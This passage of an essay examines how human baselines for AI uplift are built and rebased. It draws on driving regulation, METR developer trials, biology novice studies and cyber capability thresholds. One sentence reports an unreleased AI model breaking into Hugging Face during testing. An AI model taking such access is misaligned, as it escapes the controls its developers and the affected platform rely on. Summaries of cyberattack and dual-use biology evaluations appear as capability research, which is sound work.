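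### A numerical model of a careful driver

A numerical model describes a competent person with equations. UN Regulation No. 157 includes such a model for automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed within its lane. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

The regulation's third annex, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), uses a simulated "competent and careful human driver" to sort dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. If this driver would avoid the crash, the automated system should avoid it too. The annex describes two versions of the driver, one that reacts to danger and one that anticipates it.

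Consider the reacting driver when another car cuts in from the next lane. The simulation runs as follows:

1. The other car may drift up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane without causing a reaction, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. Once it drifts further, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
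4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.

In a simplified example, an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car at 40 km/h starts to cut in front of it. The gap closes by 6.4 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 metres before the speeds match. The simulated driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a crash, so the human standard treats a crash as preventable at 12 metres but not at 8. UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some of the crashes that this standard treats as unpreventable.

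The anticipating driver also has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds but brakes in proportion to the danger. Two scores from 0 to 1 measure the danger, one for early warning and one for critical risk. An early-warning score of 0.5 leads to gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared if there is no critical risk. A critical-risk score of 0.5 leads to braking at 5 metres per second squared, and the maximum is 6.

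This baseline is unusually complete and even includes reference tools, since the figures for the reacting driver are meant to represent attentive people in cars with driver-assistance systems. Anyone can run the equations on a new situation and get the same answer, without recruiting drivers or endangering them.

Whether the equations describe real careful drivers is a separate question. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving in the United States. In each one, another car had cut in and the real driver had avoided it by braking. They then replaced the real driver with each of the simulated ones:

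| Simulated driver's response | Reacting driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not respond | 4 | 0 |

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the reacting driver doesn't seem competent and careful enough, and the anticipating driver seems too careful. They also point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the reacting driver's figures.

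The test may be somewhat too strict for the reacting driver. In all 38 events the real driver avoided a crash, so the data exclude drivers who reacted too late. Some of the real drivers may have been quicker or luckier than a typical careful person. Even so, a legal standard is difficult to defend if the same imagined person brakes later than most of these drivers in one version and earlier than most in the other.

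UNECE is more flexible about automated driving in general. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to represent a competent and careful driver, as long as they explain their method and allow for differences between countries. This makes it easier to replace a bad driver model, but two manufacturers could use models of quite different ability.

Office work and coding are much harder to model than emergency braking. The simulated driver decides only when and how hard to brake, and physics determines whether the cars collide. A developer fixing a bug chooses among thousands of possible actions over several hours, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the result is good. The developer's tools add uncertainty because an agent can respond differently to the same request, and its maker may later change it.

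Small errors in modeling each step can also compound into a large error in the prediction for a long task. In a model where a person completes each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 60%. If the true rate for each step is 90%, the chance is only about 35%. The model would also have to account for people noticing and fixing some of their mistakes.

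Numerical models may still suit small, repeated decisions. Researchers could measure how often a developer approves an agent's request to delete files, and how that rate changes after 50 harmless requests in a row. An equation fitted to those results could help a company decide when its software should ask for confirmation, but it wouldn't describe how well the developer programs.

### What researchers should report

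McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard in August 2025 to make companies' test reports easier to check. For a human baseline, they ask for

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the AI test
- the time and resources they had, how long they actually took and how researchers motivated them.

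A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. It might say that the test would be illegal, or that models have been far ahead of experts for so long that a human score would be of little use to readers. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a model only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, another form of the "boiling frog" problem.

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on STREAM, applied the standard to three company reports, which came out in spring 2025, before the standard did. Of the 23 criteria they summarise, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test, but Google DeepMind did not. These three companies were already among the most open, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole meets the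 standard.

Wei and colleagues published a broader checklist for human baselines in 2025. Drawing on it, McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to calculate the sample size they need in advance, define "expert" and disclose whether they shortened or altered a test. According to Romero and colleagues, the reviews by Wei and colleagues found small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and missing measures of uncertainty.

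STREAM doesn't cover trials of human uplift, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, fills much of that gap with 33 guidelines. Its most practical idea may be a standard sentence for reporting results, which includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its interval, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which more evidence is needed. Reporting a claim such as "AI makes developers 20% better" in this form would require adding the missing details, such as the task and the comparison.

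The guidelines also tie the strength of a claim to how far outsiders can check it. Disclosing the method is the minimum. Sharing the data and code, having an independent party verify them, and repeating the study all justify more confidence. The guidelines are demanding, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. A small team could reasonably start with the sample size, the tool logs and blind grading, since mistakes in those are hard to fix later.

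### A specimen baseline for an ordinary developer

The following specification is invented, but researchers could carry it out as written:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Reference person | A paid software developer with three to ten years' experience who spends at least half the working week on code, has used a coding agent weekly for at least three months, and has never worked on the test codebase |
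| Reference tools | A laptop, a code editor, web search including AI-written answers, and any one of the three coding agents with the most business users in the country, on its standard paid plan with up to USD 10 of extra usage per task |
| Skill | Competent use: standard settings and public documentation, with the developer reviewing and testing the code before submitting it. Each person gets an hour's introduction to the agent and four hours to study the codebase, but no custom harness and no help from colleagues |
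| Tasks and measure | Eight tasks per person, chosen at random from 80 unpublished bug fixes, small features and security repairs in one web application, with 90 minutes for each. An attempt succeeds if the code passes hidden tests and a reviewer who doesn't know its author finds no serious fault. The measure is the share of attempts that succeed |
| Date | Agent versions on sale on 2 November 2026, with testing from 2 to 27 November and a record of any updates during that time |

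Researchers could recruit 200 developers at random from the staff lists of a variety of employers, pay them their normal hourly rate and record their screens. If the developers succeed in 960 of their 1,600 attempts, the level is 60%. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's attempts, the 95% interval is about 56% to 64%.

This baseline describes developers who are new to a codebase, like Ben in the earlier example, not those who have maintained it for years, like Ana. It also leaves out salespeople and lawyers who build software with agents, so a rule meant to cover them would need a different reference person.

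To measure the uplift from a new agent, researchers would randomly assign developers who fit this description to two arms that differ only in their tools. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, with 80% power and the conventional 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 440 developers per arm, each doing eight tasks.

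## What trials with and without AI tools have measured

Detecting a five-point uplift with the specimen baseline would take about 880 developers. METR's first trial of AI coding tools had only 16. A trial that small was possible because each developer did many tasks, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked developers to list real work they wanted to do on large open-source projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

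On the AI tasks, the developers could use any tools. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI but could use search engines. Some search engines use AI, so they may have had a little AI help on those tasks too.

The outcome was the change in completion time:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

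Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026), in its report on a follow-up trial, gives a confidence interval for this result of 2% to 39% longer. The developers were probably slower with AI, but the trial can't show whether they were slightly or much slower.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while experts in economics predicted 39% and experts in machine learning 38%. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. If these experts had set a baseline by judgement, they would have got the direction of the effect wrong, and asking the developers about their experience wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

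These developers resemble Ana in the earlier example, who knows her codebase so well that an agent has little to add. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting, and the researchers don't claim that AI slows developers down in general. They cite two earlier experiments on artificial tasks, in which AI made developers 21% and 56% faster. In the second, people built a very simple web server, a kind of program that appears many times in a model's training data.

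### When people won't work without AI

METR started its second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. METR published these results in February 2026 (a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI):

| Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
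| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone doesn't establish that AI helped. METR also considers its estimates unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

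Here is an invented example of what this does to a result. A group of developers has 100 tasks to do:

| Type of task | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Well suited to AI | 40 | 4 | 2 |

All 100 tasks would take 280 hours without AI and 194 hours with it, a reduction of 31%. If the developers submit only the ordinary tasks, the trial will measure a reduction of 5%, and the baseline, the average time without AI, will fall from 2.8 hours to 2. Randomisation can't fix either figure, because the developers choose their tasks before the random draw.

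Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of them. This separate problem makes the two sets of tasks unequal after random assignment. If developers abandon the longest tasks, the remaining ones will make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made developers even less willing to work without AI, since someone who would give it up for the higher rate might not for the lower one. Recruiting a control group that works without AI therefore depends partly on pay, and it will cost more as people come to rely on the tools.

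Recording time became harder too, because many developers worked on something else while an agent was running. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, leave it alone for 50 minutes and then spend 15 minutes checking its work. The task would take 25 minutes of the developer's attention but 75 minutes from start to finish. If the same task takes 50 minutes by hand, AI halves the time by the first measure and increases it by 50% by the second.

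METR thinks the second trial probably understates how much AI helped, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible because the people and tasks missing from the trial are the ones with the most to gain from AI. But METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The trial is least informative about the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for any rule about what a skilled developer can do.

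### What technical workers believe

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

AI tools can increase speed much more than value because people take on extra tasks that the tools make quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add almost nothing to a project that hardly needs one.

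A threefold increase in speed would cut completion time by 67%, which is far outside both intervals from the second trial. The survey covered different people and slightly later tools, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but there are good reasons to trust the survey less. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees, who know about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

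### A company that doubled its output

Studies that use company records avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the codebase.

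The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI didn't necessarily cause all of that increase, because the company and its work changed over the same months. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their estimates vary with the method:

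| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| All active developers, early 2025 and April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Each developer's own change, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| Each developer's own change, minus changes affecting everyone in the same month | 1.46 |

He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. They also tried two methods that compare AI adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted it. These give average effects of about 1.14 and 1.18 over all the months since adoption, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that both methods understate an effect that grows with use, because the methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

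That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Anyone still working without AI by then was unusual, so their results were a poor guide to how everyone else would have done without it. The researchers were running out of suitable people for the comparison, even though nobody had refused to join a control arm.

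Some developers had already started using Cursor, so the early-2025 figure isn't a baseline without AI either. It is better read as the output of that company's developers with the tools and habits of the time.

The researchers expect most companies to see smaller gains, since this one was keen on AI and didn't limit its developers' use of it. The gains also depended on the age of the codebase. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

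Pull requests are an imperfect measure of useful work, especially once managers have made them a target. He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pull requests, and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise.

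However, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A baseline that records only output would make developers in April 2026 look twice as productive as before and leave out the fact that colleagues were checking much less of their work.

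### Four studies of novices

Trials of dangerous capabilities differ in their participants and tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The other two studies, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and the one by Gupta and colleagues, took place entirely on computers and on paper.

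| Study | Participants | AI tools | Control tools | Result with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* | 153 people with little or no laboratory experience | Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Internet, with chatbots and AI search answers blocked | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the main sequence of tasks |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees with no experience of biology laboratories | OpenAI's o1 | Internet without AI | 3 of 5 and 1 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt |
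| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 biology novices | Several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Internet search with AI answers turned off | Just over 17% and about 5% accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts in four fields | One unreleased model | Traditional search engine | Uplift large enough to matter in one field |

People in the AI arms of the two laboratory trials could use the internet as well.

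### Novices in a laboratory

The 153 participants in the larger trial worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. All of them, including those later assigned to the control arm, had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment. The researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but four of the 76 people in the control arm still admitted to occasionally using AI for studying. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

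Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without, so the measured uplift is −1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval, calculated with Newcombe's standard method for comparing two success rates, runs from about −10 to +7 points. This is fairly good evidence against an uplift of 15 points for these people, models and tasks.

The ratio of success rates is much less certain. The researchers estimate it at 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), so people with models might have been about a quarter as likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. A regulator could conclude that the models had stayed below a threshold of 15 points, but not whether they had doubled the success rate, because the baseline was so close to zero.

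The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the control arm to succeed, and a separate group of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12%. The observed rate was 6.6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%, so the researchers' figure was clearly too high, but the forecasters' could still be right. On one of the individual tasks, however, 55% of novices without AI succeeded, far more than the researchers had anticipated.

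Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. It suggests that a novice with models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm completed the step. The trial doesn't establish that models make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, or that models don't help them.

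In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without o1, a random split would still have put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that ten people are too few for a statistical conclusion.

Participants who got stuck received brief help from an expert and could try again. Including these second attempts, the paper reports totals of four out of five with AI and three out of five without, although its description of the second attempts adds up to only two out of five without. On either count, help and a second attempt at least doubled the control arm's success rate. "Novices with internet access" is therefore an incomplete baseline unless the number of attempts and the help allowed are also specified.

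Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, since AI can't add much when most people already succeed. The drawback is that such tasks may also be too hard for people with AI. In the larger trial, hardly anybody in either arm finished the main sequence, which left little to compare.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a much larger effect. Its abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

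odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is accuracy with the models and p₀ is accuracy without them. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points, so they were roughly three and a half times as accurate with the models. The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies would differ much more if the baseline were higher. For example, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 50% success rate to about 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

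The interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, all the written and multiple-choice results come from ten people, who alternated between working with and without models over two months. They could have learned something from a model on one task and used it on the next. The other 47 participants, who could all program, were randomly assigned to one condition and usually did a single long task.

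Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks where the researchers had expert scores. On a virology test, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, and the experts scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have outscored the novices with more time.

On one long task, the models didn't help. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference the researchers treat as negligible. Everyone had received the published paper behind the task, so participants without models didn't have to find the most useful source themselves. The comparison is imperfect because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, it suggests that one good document can remove much of the advantage of having a chatbot.

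Gupta and colleagues recruited people with a little relevant knowledge. In three of the four fields, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course but not finished a degree in the subject, which is more precise than OpenAI's definition of a novice. The researchers tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

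Participants wrote plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans showed a material improvement. The company then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

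Strict conditions reduce false alarms but also make a real effect easier to miss. Each field had only 35 to 49 people per group, so a result of "no material uplift" does not rule out a smaller effect. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed effects in opposite directions.

The experts also judged that 19% to 69% of the assisted work, depending on the field, contained expert-level instruction from the model, but only one field showed material uplift.

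### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain some of the variation in results. A chatbot can answer a written question, but it can't do hands-on work for the user. In the large laboratory trial, participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Software falls in between, since an agent can do the work itself but may miss the unwritten rules of an old codebase.

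Differences in skill are harder to interpret. The developers in METR's first group knew their projects very well but had limited experience with AI agents, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. At the company He and colleagues studied, output kept rising as developers used AI more. This could mean practice helps, or that productive people use AI more because they have more to do. In the laboratory trial, novices who used the models heavily weren't significantly more successful than those who used them little.

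A trial's result can reverse depending on which outcome is measured. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI were slightly less likely to complete the main sequence but more likely to reach almost every intermediate step. Completion is the better measure for a policy about successful attacks, but a policy meant to give early warning might reasonably use the intermediate steps, because people who get further with today's models may finish with next year's.

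Better models alone may not explain the rest of the difference, because the studies differed in other ways too. RAND's earlier experiment, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, used models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference among 15 teams planning biological attacks. The computer-based study used models from 2025 and found a large difference, but it also had different participants and questions. METR's ten returning developers come closest to a fair comparison over time, but they chose which tasks to submit.

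The randomised trials here all compared people who had AI with people who were supposed to have none, so they don't measure uplift over what people can already do with AI tools on the market. This is one reason to be careful with numerical thresholds in biology, where Anterola and colleagues found insufficient evidence to support one.

### How quickly a measured level goes out of date

A task that takes an experienced developer 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with AI, according to the estimate from METR's first trial, which ended in June 2025. According to the second trial's estimate for returning developers, it would take 82 minutes, 31% less than the first estimate. Both estimates are uncertain and the second is probably biased, but a regulator still using the first in 2026 would have had little reason to believe that it described developers at that time.

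A baseline can also go out of date within a single company. He et al. estimate that after three months with AI, developers at one company produced 1.51 times as many pull requests as before, and after nine months, 1.99 times as many. A baseline from the third month would have been about 24% too low by the ninth. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, which had become the company's main coding agent, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Even "a developer with a coding agent" therefore meant something quite different by the end of that period.

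Tools can also change during a trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of the eight-week laboratory trial, and the researchers gave it to the AI arm. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and warned that newer models and more practised users could produce different results.

Measurements of people working without AI go out of date more slowly than measurements of people working with it, because people's unaided abilities usually change less in a year than the tools do. New measurements without AI are also becoming harder to collect. METR expects randomised trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes more effort by comparison, and the fact that some developers turned down its second trial suggests that some people won't work without AI at any ordinary rate of pay.

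## How a baseline should be updated as tools change

When a baseline goes out of date, a company or regulator can keep it fixed at its original date, let it follow the current market, or rebase it. Rebasing means replacing the baseline with a new one by a stated procedure, on a schedule or after a particular event.

### Five small releases under three rules

In this invented example, the reference person starts with a 10% chance of success at a task. Five new models then come out one after another, each adding 4 percentage points. A rule requires safeguards for any model with an uplift of 10 points or more.

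| Release | Success rate | Uplift over the starting tools | Uplift over the previous release | Uplift with rebasing after every second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 18% | 8 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 22% | 12 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Fourth | 26% | 16 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 30% | 20 points | 4 points | 4 points |

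If the baseline is fixed at one date, the third model reaches the threshold, and the total uplift is 20 points by the fifth model. No model ever reaches the threshold if the baseline is updated to match the current market, even though people have become three times as likely to succeed.

Rebasing after every second release doesn't help, because the count resets to zero before it reaches 10. If the regulator rebased after every third release, the third model would need safeguards. Whether the rule had any effect would then depend on how the rebasing dates lined up with the release dates.

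### Keeping a fixed date

The best reason to keep a fixed date is that nobody can weaken the rule by releasing more models. Companies also know years in advance what they must compare their models with, and the public can compare a result from 2026 with one from 2028.

The choice of baseline year strongly affects how strict the rule is. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi asks why OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline year for AI self-improvement. He thought the models available when he wrote would already have been very close to the High threshold if measured from 2021.

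The main objection to a fixed-date threshold is that every new model eventually crosses it, and it then no longer helps identify which releases deserve a closer look. In the example, all models from the third onwards need safeguards.

Supporters can reply that higher thresholds should be added without changing the starting point. Anterola and colleagues propose a series of such thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lowest if it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once, using a fixed harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. No model from before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The higher thresholds cover finding flaws in real software and breaking into well-defended systems without human help.

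To avoid a result that depends on a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This doesn't work with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, because its lower end is above zero after just one success. Running more attempts would therefore make any model more likely to reach the rung. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, which they also recommend, limits the problem, and requiring two or three successes would reduce it further.

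A ladder works well for tests of a model alone. It is less useful when a rule concerns uplift over a past year's tools, because researchers can no longer measure that uplift in a trial.

### Following the current market

The case for a current-market baseline is that it measures the difference a company's own decision makes. It also doesn't need a committee to update it if researchers measure it again for each release.

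The five small releases are the obvious objection to the rule. Its defenders can reply that no single company controls the total, so each company would answer for its own 4 points, and a government would track the 20 and act on them. That division of labour is sensible, but it requires a government that does its part. According to Anterola and colleagues, no existing body can enforce a common minimum for cyber capabilities across companies, and California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework.

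When a rule's baseline is what people can currently do, new AI tools can also loosen the rule for later models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, may become relative to people. The limits could evolve as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". If that phrase includes what people can do with AI tools, every release raises human capabilities and so allows the next model to be stronger. The limits would move much more slowly if it covers only what people can do unaided.

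OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the main metric for such limits. Perplexity doesn't depend on what tools people have, so it is steadier than a human baseline. Someone would still have to decide which perplexity score corresponds to which level of human ability.

### Rebasing on a schedule or after an event

Rebasing keeps the baseline tied to people and tools that researchers can still test, and each change leaves a dated record that outsiders can criticise. But whoever decides when to rebase can choose a time that suits them. For example, a company could rebase when its next model is about to reach the threshold, so that the model falls short of it.

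Critics have raised a similar worry about companies' safety policies in general. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, says it would be troubling if companies gave certain risks a lower priority just as AI systems were getting close to posing them.

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules are an example of what can happen when a company postpones an update. As Anterola and colleagues recount, one version of its policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but did not yet set a threshold. The next major version, in February 2026, dropped the category without setting one. Two months later, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview crossed no formal threshold because the company had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic could still take its own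 precautions, but outsiders had no earlier commitment to check them against.

A plan to update is also weak if it has no date. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, it had announced a rewrite but doesn't appear to have published it.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is replacing its safety rules because it found that Astra might be Critical and because one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework to codify new safety practices. This framework may or may not be the promised replacement.

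Defenders of rebasing usually argue that the rule-maker can fix in advance the dates and events that trigger an update, and publish each result under both the old and the new baseline. OpenAI's experience suggests that an event meant to prompt an update before a model becomes dangerous must also occur well below the dangerous level, because writing the update takes months.

### Linking the old tools to the new ones

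Statisticians who measure inflation face much the same problem, since shoppers don't buy what they bought forty years ago. The main US consumer price index still sets average prices in 1982–84 at 100, even though the goods it covers have changed many times. When one product replaces another, statisticians can compare the prices of the two while both are being sold, and use the comparison to join the new price series to the old one.

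Researchers could join AI baselines in the same way. Each time the tools change, they run a trial in which one arm has the old tools and the other has the new ones:

link = P(success with the new tools) − P(success with the old tools)

total uplift = first link + second link + … + latest link

For the five releases, the sum is

(14 − 10) + (18 − 14) + (22 − 18) + (26 − 22) + (30 − 26) = 30 − 10 = 20 points.

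Each success rate between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain.

By the fifth release, no participant has to work without AI, because the last trial compares people who have the fifth model with people who have the fourth. This matters because METR had a lot of trouble finding developers who would work without AI. Some people might still refuse to go back to last year's agent, but they would be giving up much less than if they had to work without AI.

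Linking can't recover gains that nobody measured at the time. If a company starts a chain today, it begins with today's tools and leaves out the gains AI has already added since 2021, unless researchers can estimate them some other way.

Errors also build up along the chain. Suppose that each of the five trials has 400 people per arm and that different people take part each time. The estimated gain would be about 4 points in each trial, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points in the first and 6 in the fifth. None of the five gains would be statistically significant. They would add up to 20 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 32. A single trial of the same size comparing the fifth model directly with the starting tools would narrow that interval to about 15 to 25, if such a trial were still possible.

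A company therefore must not count an inconclusive link as zero. If it did so five times, it would report no uplift even though the combined evidence points to a substantial one. It should carry forward each estimate with its margin of error, even when the estimate looks negligible.

### Where the links break

Linking trials assumes that people who have the new tools in one trial will do about as well as people who have those same tools as the "old" ones in the next. If they don't, something other than the tools has changed.

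The tool may change between trials. Suppose the company quietly improves its second model after the second trial, so that people who use it succeed 20% of the time instead of 18%. The third trial then finds a gain of only 2 points (22 − 20), and the gains from all the trials add up to 18 points instead of 20, because no trial measured the 2-point improvement.

By the third trial, participants may also be so used to newer models that they have forgotten how to get good results from the second one. If they succeed with it only 15% of the time, the third link is 7 points and the total is 23, with the extra 3 points due to forgetting. The developer who could no longer work well without AI had the same problem, though it should be milder when the older tool is only a year old.

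A different error occurs when the trials recruit different kinds of users. Suppose that people new to AI gain 4 points from each of five releases and practised users gain 6. If the trials of the first two releases recruit newcomers and the trials of the last three recruit practised users, the measured gains add up to 26 points. That total is wrong for both groups, because newcomers would have gained 20 points over the five releases and practised users 30.

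Tasks also become less useful as tools improve, because once 95% of people succeed, no later model can add more than 5 points. Researchers then need harder tasks, but a gain of 4 points on those isn't equivalent to a gain of 4 points on the old ones. The best they can do is give both sets of tasks to the same participants at the changeover and report two separate series from then on.

Finally, some gains can't be added together, even if researchers measure each one perfectly. Suppose two rival companies release models in the same month, and either model raises success from 18% to 22%. Someone with both models may succeed only 22% of the time, because the two give the same advice. Adding both links would then give a gain of 8 points when the actual gain is 4. To avoid this, researchers should test the second model on people who already have the first. A policy that uses ratios has to multiply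 its links instead of adding them. The ratios here are about 1.40, 1.29, 1.22, 1.18 and 1.15, and their product is 3.

Comparing the overlapping arms of successive trials will reveal many of these breaks, but it won't always show which one occurred. A mismatch of 3 points could come from an updated tool, different recruits or forgotten skills. Two of these errors could also cancel out and leave no mismatch.

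### New norms for intelligence tests

Psychologists have rebased intelligence tests for decades. A test's publisher sets its scale, or "norms", so that the average score in a representative sample is 100. During the twentieth century, each new generation answered more questions correctly, so average scores on old norms rose above 100. Publishers responded by testing new samples and resetting the average to 100.

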